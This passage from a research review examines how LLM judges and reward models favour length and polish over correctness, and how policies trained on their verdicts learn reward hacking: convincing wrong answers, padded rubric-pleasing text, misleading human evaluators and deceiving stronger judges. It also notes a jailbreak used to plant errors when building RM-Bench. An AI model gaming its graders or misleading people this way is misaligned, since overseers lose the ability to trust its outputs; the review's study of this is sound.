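Good results on numerical constraints may not carry over to budgets, where a judge has to add up costs. IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench describe their numerical constraints as counts and limits, such as the number of words or sentences, and neither mentions adding up costs. Yet models often break budgets when they write travel plans. In *TravelEval* (2026), only 31% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans and 38% of GPT-4o's stayed within the budget.

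A program can do the addition, and *TREK* (2026), another travel benchmark, scores plans with a fixed cost model. In about half of its feasible tasks, the budget is only 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest plan that meets the other constraints. An error as large as the Madrid reply's, which understates its cost by 8%, could easily make an over-budget plan look affordable there.

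## Whether polish outweighs correctness in a judge's verdict

A judge can add up the Madrid costs, find the missing $50 and still prefer the reply with the mistake. Suppose the user sets no budget, and a rival reply lists the same four prices in one plain sentence with the correct total of $630. A judge that skips the addition will probably choose the tidy table because layout is the only difference it has found. A judge that does the addition may still choose the table if it gives layout more weight than a correct total. Checking the sum would help the first judge, but the second already does that and needs to give the error more weight.

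Most planted-error tests cannot show whether polish (length, formatting, tone and fluency) can outweigh an error, because both versions of the answer are equally polished. In Doddapaneni and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4-Turbo missed many errors, but when it saw each pair of answers in both orders, it almost never preferred the flawed one both times. To measure the effect of polish, a test has to give the wrong answer the better presentation.

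### How RM-Bench separates polish from correctness

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench in 2024 to test reward models this way. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, math, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For the chat questions, they used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o add factual errors to its own answers, and people checked the results. For math and code, they sampled GPT-4o's answers until they had one right and one wrong.

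GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that it existed in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
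| **Right answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three comparisons where the right answer has the richer style. In the normal comparisons, the styles match, and in the hard ones, the wrong answer has the richer style.

Two hypothetical reward models show why all three figures are useful. The first cannot detect errors and adds two points for each step up in style. It scores 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal ones, where it has to guess, and 0% on hard ones. The second scores style the same way but also adds one point for a correct answer. It scores 100% on easy and normal comparisons, so it detects the errors, but 0% on hard ones, because a step up in style adds more points than correctness. A model that missed every error and ignored style would score 50% on all three, so hard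 accuracy well below 50% means that the model is choosing wrong answers because of their style.

The sentences about Schrödinger's cat show this on a small scale. The longer wrong sentence outscored the correct one by 0.18 points. By the formula used in training, that gap gives the correct sentence this chance of being preferred:

$$\sigma(4.48 - 4.66) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.18}} \approx 0.455$$

The wrong sentence therefore has a 54.5% chance of being preferred. The error lowered its score by only 0.01 points, while seven extra words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised it by 0.19. Although a 54.5% preference is close to neutral, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring answer would keep the wrong one every time.

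Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average on RM-Bench in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy was 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code. Both are well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so missed errors alone cannot explain the result.

The hard comparisons do not isolate formatting or tone, because the answers also differ in detail. The short chat answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong answers average more than 400. Hard accuracy therefore measures how a model weighs an error against detail and formatting together. Some of the preference for the longest answers may be legitimate, since someone who wanted a thorough explanation might reasonably accept one mistake in exchange for that much more information.

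A high score on hard comparisons does not always indicate a good judge either. SOLAR-10.7B had the highest accuracy of the 20 leading models on hard comparisons, at 69.4%, but scored only 57.5% on easy ones. It apparently preferred short answers, which raises accuracy when the correct answer is shorter but lowers it when the correct answer is longer.

### Reward models since 2024

Reward models have improved greatly on this test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new series from Skywork AI, which also made the 2024 leader. The table compares some models in the series with older ones.

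| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The last model, an experimental version trained on more data, loses only four points between easy and hard comparisons. Its normal accuracy is also 22 points above the 2024 leader's, so it detects more errors and style sways it less. The training data cannot explain all of this improvement, because the Qwen3 model in the table is about the same size as the main Llama model and learned from the same data, yet scored 16 points lower on hard comparisons. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) still described the series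 as the state of the art in resisting the influence of length and formatting.

These scores do not hold for every kind of error, since a model from the same series did little better than chance on IF-RewardBench's broken constraints.

Some newer reward models have also overcorrected for length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had a small Llama model solve grade-school math problems many times. For each problem they kept one wrong and one correct solution, both usually under 200 words, and had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model that judged only correctness would score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often, whether it saw the original or the expanded version.

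An older reward model based on DeBERTa did much better with the long version. It was no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, so it had been rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models did worse with the long version, sometimes scoring a concise wrong solution above a wordy right one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. The main 8B Llama model in the Skywork series was among those that overcorrected, although it scored 97.0% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. Perhaps it accepts extra length that adds information, as in RM-Bench's detailed answers, but not padding in the solution to a simple sum.

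### Polished and padded errors

RM-Bench was designed for reward models, but Li and colleagues tested LLM judges in a similar way, using the planted errors in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*. Each pair contains one of four equally common kinds of error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, a qualified statement turned into an absolute one, or a missing condition that the answer needed, such as a warning about who should not take a drug.

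Seven judges saw each pair in three versions. The plain version was the original. For the polished version, GPT-4o rewrote the text in a more formal and authoritative tone, keeping the length within 20% of the original. For the padded version, it expanded only the wrong answer, to about twice its length. The judges were prompted to pick the answer that was better overall, "more accurate, complete, and reliable."

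A judge counted as resisting polish only if it chose the right answer in both the plain and the polished versions, and the same rule applied to padding. The table shows results for the full set and for a hard subset of 245 pairs, along with the share of missing conditions each judge caught in that subset.

| Judge | Polished, full set | Padded, full set | Polished, hard subset | Padded, hard subset | Omissions, hard subset |
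|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.7% | 92.9% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 85.5% | 71.8% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 85.3% | 77.5% | 70.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 82.0% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 64.0% | 73.9% | 32.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 20.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.8% | 51.0% | 15.9% | 10.6% | 62.8% |

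Formal language made little difference on the full set, where six of the seven judges scored above 90%. That is weak evidence against a preference for polish, because the rewriting applied to both answers and gave the wrong one no advantage. Padding did favor the wrong answer, and it sharply lowered some judges' scores. GPT-4o scored 90.3% with the polished pairs, so it must have been right on at least 90.3% of the plain ones. It scored 62.0% on the padded pairs, so doubling the length of the wrong answer lowered its score by at least 28 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost at least 31 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost very little.

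GPT-4o and Llama had identified the right answer in these pairs before the padding was added, so they were not simply unable to find the errors. The padding changed their verdicts without correcting anything, perhaps because it outweighed the error or made it harder to find.

### How to read the hard subset

Li and colleagues included a pair in the hard subset if at least one of the seven judges got its plain version wrong. This removed the 88% of pairs that every judge got right, which guaranteed lower scores on the rest, with the largest drops for the judges that had made the most mistakes. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer in only 12.5% of the subset's 152 pairs with an invented fact, so the subset consists largely of pairs it got wrong. Its 10.6% accuracy with padding reflects how the researchers chose the pairs as well as how it responds to length.

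The same caution applies to the subset's results on omissions, which come from just 39 pairs. Sonnet had the best overall accuracy in the subset, at 89.7%, but caught only 59.2% of the missing conditions, against 70.5% for Haiku, a gap that could be due to chance. Sonnet does seem to be the weakest judge on omissions, though, because across 523 pairs in the full set it chose the complete answer 86% of the time, while the other six judges ranged from 92% to 95%.

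Length may be part of the reason. Deleting a condition usually makes the wrong answer shorter, so a judge biased toward long answers will tend to choose the correct one. On the full set, the judges that did best on omissions tended to do worst on padding, with a rank correlation of −0.75. GPT-4o-mini caught 95% of the omissions but scored only 51.0% with padding. With only seven judges, this evidence is no more than suggestive.

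The judges did not show a similar preference for confident language. When the wrong answer had an absolute statement in place of a careful one, they chose the careful answer between 94% and 99% of the time on the full set.

Judges do much worse on answer pairs designed to mislead them. Li and colleagues compared judges on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, a version with biasing material added to the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right answer in both presentation orders 66% of the time on the original benchmark and about 16% on the altered one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell less, from 87% to 71%. The two sets contain similar tasks but not matched pairs, so part of each drop may come from differences in difficulty.

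### Evidence that length has stopped mattering

The largest recent study of LLM judges found almost no preference for long answers. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. On MT-Bench, this correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges and below 0.005 for 17 of them. They conclude that length is much less of a practical concern than it was in 2023, at least with a standard prompt for comparing two answers. They tested only one such prompt and turned off extended reasoning in the models that use it.

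Six of Li and colleagues' seven judges also appear in this study, and the results look contradictory. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the smallest correlations, 0.0011, but changed its verdict on 34% of pairs when the wrong answer was padded. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.0031 and changed its verdict on 33%.

Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. The padding test changed the length of one answer and left its error in place. On MT-Bench, the longer answer may also be more accurate, more repetitive or further off topic. A judge that rewards length in some pairs and penalizes it in others can have a correlation near zero, and a perfectly fair judge would have a positive one if longer answers were usually better. The correlation helps check whether a leaderboard systematically favors wordy models. The padding test better shows whether extra words can rescue a wrong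 answer, and for several widely used judges they could. Sonnet's results suggest that this weakness is fading in stronger models.

Aspects of presentation other than length can also affect a judge's score. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges answers with the same content but different framing. Some changes left the answer's text untouched, such as a label attributing it to GPT-4 or GPT-2, or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. The judges' scores still shifted, and unfavorable cues lowered them more than favorable ones raised them. Since the facts and reasoning were the same, differences in error detection cannot account for the shifts. But the test does not show how often such a cue would lead a judge to score a wrong answer above a right one, and the judges, which included GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, are no longer the best available.

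### Where the preference comes from

Reward models learn from people's choices, and people respond to presentation too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that human raters and reward models both sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that went along with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. In the preference data they examined, agreeing with the user's views made an answer more likely to be preferred.

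In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive answers sounded. Human raters perceived fewer factual errors in assertive answers, which suggests that the tone made errors harder to notice, not that raters knowingly traded accuracy for tone. Overall preference ratings also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. A reward model trained on such ratings will learn to reward polish even if every rater was trying to choose the more accurate answer.

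Current reward models show similar tendencies. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, so in those cases agreement with the user outweighed correctness. When the correct answer began with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong answer also fell, by 22.6% on average.

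Even a mild imbalance in the data can have a large effect. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that found the longer answer was the preferred one in 56% to 63% of pairs across open datasets. Suppose it wins 60% of the time and a reward model has nothing but length to go on. The loss is smallest when the model predicts a 60% chance for the longer answer, which requires a score difference of

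$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A fixed bonus of 0.41 points for the longer answer would more than cancel the 0.01 points deducted for the error about Schrödinger's cat. Longer answers may deserve to win more often than not, because many contain more useful information. But the bonus can produce the wrong verdict when the longer answer is wrong and the model deducts little for the error.

If labelers miss errors because they only read the answers, letting them check the answers should produce better reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this early in their project. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1 points. When labelers could also use search engines and other language models, and had to search for factual questions, the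 gain was 3.2 points. The average covers many abilities, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from catching factual errors.

### Methods for removing the preference

The Skywork series relied on better data. Its developers collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and used human labels, language models and earlier reward models to select 26 million of them. An experimental version also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. It scored seven points higher on RM-Bench's hard comparisons than the version trained without the swapped pairs. The gain suggests that many public preference labels were reversed, though some of it may come from having more data.

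Wang and colleagues kept the same training data but changed how much each pair counted. They trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B, then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect its performance on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should improve the hard results but worsen the easy ones, and trained the model again. They also calculated a second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject area.

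| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

Hard accuracy rose by 14 points with the first set of weights, but easy accuracy fell by the same amount and normal accuracy barely moved. The model depended less on style without becoming better at telling right answers from wrong ones of the same style. SteerRM, an earlier method that edits a model's internal features without retraining it, similarly raised another reward model's hard accuracy by about 10 points without changing its normal accuracy. By contrast, the Skywork series improved on all three kinds of comparison. The reweighting used RM-Bench to set its targets, so the gains there partly come from optimizing for the test. On RewardBench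 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen.

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to list the differences between two answers, label each as material or immaterial, write criteria based on the material ones and then give its verdict. Length and decorative formatting count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. A wrong verdict gets no reward, and the reward for a correct one depends on how many of the differences in a reference list the judge identified. A judge that chose the right answer but found only half of those differences would get about half the reward.

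The 8B version averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for the best other open model Chen and colleagues included. They did not include the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose best model averages 96.0%. RIGHTDIFF reached only 63.2% on code, where a judge may have to work out what the program does to see that a difference matters.

Fein and colleagues tried a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in space. They averaged the points for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and took the direction from one average to the other as the model's representation of length. They then removed the component along that direction from every new answer before the model scored it.

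Removing the direction associated with length made the scores depend much less on length. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between length and score for the old DeBERTa model fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while the five models' average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging. It did not work for agreement with the user, because it also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right. Xu and colleagues could likewise restore a judge's original scores by shifting its internal state away from the direction associated with a misleading cue, but developers using a commercial judge do not have the access to the model's internal state that this requires.

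Removing reward models' preference for a particular length did little to help them find correct answers. Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose the best of 64 solutions to grade-school math problems. Removing the preference cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, but the share of chosen solutions that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

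## Whether training on judges' verdicts teaches polish over correctness

Training on a judge's verdicts changes what the model writes, whereas using the judge to choose among finished answers only selects from what the model already writes. If the judge regularly accepts one kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce more answers of that kind, and its scores will rise even if it gets no better at the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

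### How a missed error becomes a training signal

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the scores of several answers to the same question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The size of each adjustment depends on the score's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are.

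Suppose the policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge gives one of them a 1 and the others a 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted answer gets an adjustment of (1 − 0.125)/0.354, or 2.47. On an easier question, the judge might accept six of eight answers, including a wrong one. The average is then 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.463, so the wrong answer gets an adjustment of 0.54. The same mistake therefore has more than four times as much weight on the hard question.

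Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy against seven judges after teaching it to write occasional empty answers that some judges wrongly accept. They multiplied how often the policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it, and predicted that the policy would first exploit the flaw with the highest product. By this measure, an empty answer that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is a bigger risk than one written 1% of the time and accepted 90% of the time. The prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, while predictions from the acceptance rate alone were right in 6. The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems.

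Lyu and colleagues observed no exploitation within 300 training steps in control runs where the policy had not learned to write empty answers. A judge's flaw does little harm if the policy almost never produces the answer that triggers it. But policies often produce wrong totals and false facts, so a judge that accepts those errors will reward them from the start of training.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

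Zhou derived a formula for how far a judge's pass rate exceeds the policy's true accuracy. The judge passes the right answers that it does not wrongly reject, plus the wrong answers that it accepts. If a is the policy's accuracy, f the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate (the share of right answers that the judge rejects), then

$$\text{pass rate} = a(1 - r) + (1 - a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

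$$\text{gap} = (1 - a)f - ar$$

Before training, 20.9% of Qwen3-4B's grade-school math answers were right. The judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would accept 201 of the 209 right ones and 515 of the 791 wrong ones, so about 28% of the accepted answers would be right. The share of answers the judge accepted was 51 percentage points higher than the share that were right.

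After training, accuracy was 20.2%, the false acceptance rate was 90.6% and the false rejection rate was 3.5%. The gap had grown to 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035, or 0.72. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would now accept 195 right ones and 723 wrong ones, so an accepted answer was right about 21% of the time. Picking an answer at random would do almost as well. (These error rates come from one of three training runs, and the average gap across all three was 0.74.)

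Since the false acceptance rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A policy that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 0.10, however bad the judge is.

### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou then trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems from GSM8K and graded them without a reference answer. Training then used pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same problem, making the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but neither the judge nor the training process had access to the results.

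At the judge's original error rates, about 70% of such pairs would contain two wrong answers, by a rough estimate that treats answers to the same problem as independent. These pairs show the policy which of two errors the judge accepts, but give it no example of a correct solution.

On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou continued the training for five rounds, the pass rate stayed around 0.9 and accuracy did not clearly change.

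Training changed the judge along with the policy, so the model might have become a more lenient grader. To rule this out, Zhou had the original model grade answers from before and after training on 128 of the test problems. Its false acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The rate also rose for larger models, from 44% to 93% with 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% with 14 billion.

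In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact final answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap changed by less than one point, so the judge's verdicts, not the training algorithm, caused the inflation. The small gain also suggests that the policy had little room to improve in this setup. Flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the rise in false acceptance is stronger evidence.

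After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average than before. They were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors. This fits the view that judges reward whatever looks correct, and a preference for long answers cannot explain it. The judge was able to catch these errors, since it rejected nearly all of them when it had to write down its own answer first.

Policies may exploit answer length. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers to factual questions and mislead the policy during training.

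### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows how often each judge accepted wrong answers from before training, wrong answers from after training, and right answers from after training. The panel accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all do.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
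|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of three | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The policy's errors also became more convincing to models from other companies, so the effect was not limited to a quirk of its own judge. Requiring a unanimous verdict from a panel helped little. In the run with the smallest effect, an answer that passed the panel was right only about 23% of the time, compared with 21% for an answer that passed Qwen3-4B alone. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

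Using the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward did not help either. The panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change. The policy had apparently learned to write errors that convince judges in general.

### Where the gap is small

The policies in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and Zhou suppressed their reasoning to keep accuracy low. When the policies could write out their reasoning, they were right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and their accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the policy was truthful 89% of the time before training, and the judge's pass rate after training was 4 points below the policy's accuracy.

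The gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. In one of the tests with written reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the gap was small, mainly because few answers were wrong.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs. Accuracy did not change significantly in any of the five runs. Answers became longer in the three runs where the pass rate rose, so the policy may have relied partly on length to pass.

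A judge can favor convincing errors even when no model is trained on its verdicts. Another small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasoned normally while writing 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then graded them itself. When one program was picked at random for each problem, the judge's approval rate exceeded the actual success rate on tests by about 20 points. Picking the judge's favorite of the 16 instead widened the gap to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

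### Reward models and the policies they train

If policies inherit their judges' weaknesses, training with a reward model that is less swayed by polish should produce a policy that relies less on polish. Liu and colleagues looked for this pattern with RM-Bench. They used four reward models, each trained on a different set of human or automated preferences, and the four policies other researchers had trained with them.

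Reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat questions produced policies whose benchmark scores depended less on length and formatting. Across math, code and safety, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench results and its policy's performance was 0.55. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). For RewardBench, an older benchmark, the correlation was only 0.21 (p = 0.51).

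This is weak evidence. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of the three areas, and points from the same model are not independent. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code. They did this because code tends to have a consistent style, but the choice could have affected the result.

### Whether training teaches models to mislead people

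Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against a reward model, which is itself trained on human preferences, so a policy that learns to score well with the reward model may also become better at convincing people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

In the first task, a policy read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the story. In the second task, another policy wrote programs, and students had ten minutes to test them. The policy's reward depended on whether its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

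| Task and reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Before training, the story model sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing.

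However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems with the story experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the reward models were never given the story, so they could not check whether the policy's answers were correct. The policy itself was usually given too little of the story to answer the question, which kept it from reliably learning to answer correctly.

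They repeated the training with the general reward model, this time showing both models the full story and using a newer policy that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. The newer policy probably helped stop the hacking, because the hacking also disappeared when they cut the stories short again, although accuracy then stayed near chance.

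Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the prompts, but did not retrain that policy. The original study is therefore better evidence about training with a judge that cannot check the facts than about preference training in general.

### Rubrics that reward completeness over accuracy

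Rubrics are supposed to make a judge's verdict depend less on its general impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds in training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with detailed rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers.

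With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria the policy had just begun to get credit for and calculated the share that all three panel members considered unmet. In medicine, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% later. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Often the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion.

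Training with the stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows how training with the stronger judge changed the panel's seven-point ratings, also without the rubric.

| Quality | Change after training |
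|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The rubrics are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or other faults. A model trained on them can therefore earn more points by adding material, even if some of it is false. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became much longer during training and contained more incorrect claims. A preference for polish doesn't fully explain this, because the rubrics rewarded some of the added material. The result is consistent with the view that judges check only what they are told to check.

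The team trained each version only once and had no human ratings of overall quality, so the evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from other models' judgments. A stronger judge's approval can also be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained against non-reasoning judges gained reward while their scores from a stronger judge fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with the stronger judge by learning to deceive it.

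### When training on a judge's verdicts works

Training can also improve a policy when the judge is good at finding violations. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) built a 14-billion-parameter judge that checks an answer against a list of the user's constraints, giving an explanation and a verdict for each. Because language models often miscount, the researchers used programs to correct the length measurements in the judge's training data. On four test sets, the judge's F1 on violated constraints ranged from 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.57 to 0.79 for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model that used the same lists.

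They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B with three different judges. IF-CRITIC's reward was the share of constraints it marked as met. The table shows the share of constraints the trained models followed on three benchmarks. Multi-IF tests conversations, CFBench covers many types of constraint, and SysBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt.

| Judge used in training | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench | SysBench |
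|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 79% | 60.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 51.9% | 81% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 52.6% | 83% | 76.3% |
| IF-CRITIC | 58.8% | 85% | 81.2% |

The judge that caught violations best produced the best policy on every benchmark. GPT-4o graded CFBench and SysBench, so some of those gains could come from answers that appeal to judges, but programs check the constraints in Multi-IF. The reward model was the experimental Skywork version, which was of little use for teaching a policy to follow constraints despite its strong resistance to polish.

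*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which makes sense if the errors are random. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of right answers and a random 65% of wrong ones, and each accepted answer earns one point. Right answers still earn 0.31 points more on average, so training favors them. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the judge mistakenly accepts.

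### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the judge by comparing a math answer with the known result, running tests on code or counting the words in a reply. Researchers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Besides Zhou's control experiment, there is evidence from Wen, Zhong and colleagues, who found that training on true correctness made their models more accurate and that these models' errors misled people much less often.

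In *TinyJudge*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared rewards from programs with rewards from an LLM judge for instruction-following. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of constraints: those a program can check, such as length; those that need a judge, such as tone; and both together. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the policy trained only on judged constraints got the highest rewards during training but the lowest test scores. On IFEval, a benchmark of program-checkable constraints, it scored 77.8%, compared with 78.4% for the policy trained on both sets and 80.8% for the one trained only on program-checked constraints.

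The last policy has an advantage on IFEval, which tests the kind of constraint that policy was trained on. But on CFBench, which includes both kinds, it also beat the policy trained only on judged constraints and did about as well as the mixed one. The high training rewards are less informative, because the judged constraints may have been easier to meet.

Exact checks cover only part of what makes an answer good. A program that compares final answers can reward a solution with faulty reasoning, and one that adds up costs doesn't measure whether a travel plan suits the user.

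### How developers combine rewards

Leading laboratories appear to use both kinds of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, programs and judges that write out evaluations all have a role in large-scale training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi in noting that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. Neither paper gives the weight the laboratories assign to each reward, so it is unclear how much a leading model's training depends on judges' opinions.

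There is some evidence that combining exact checks and rubrics can work better than using either reward alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that got better results this way, using exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones.

When programs and judges both score an answer, the weight given to each can determine whether training favors correctness over polish. Zeng and colleagues replaced their large judge with three tiny ones and added the average of the judges' verdicts to the average of the programs' verdicts, so each part is worth up to 1 point. Suppose programs check that the Madrid costs add up to the stated total and that the trip costs less than $600, while a judge checks for a friendly tone. The reply with the false total fails both program checks but passes on tone, so it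 gets 1 point. A correct reply that stays within the budget but sounds too blunt also gets 1 point, so training would not favor either. Doubling the weight of the program checks would give the correct reply 2 points and leave the other at 1.

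## Whether a better judging procedure catches the errors

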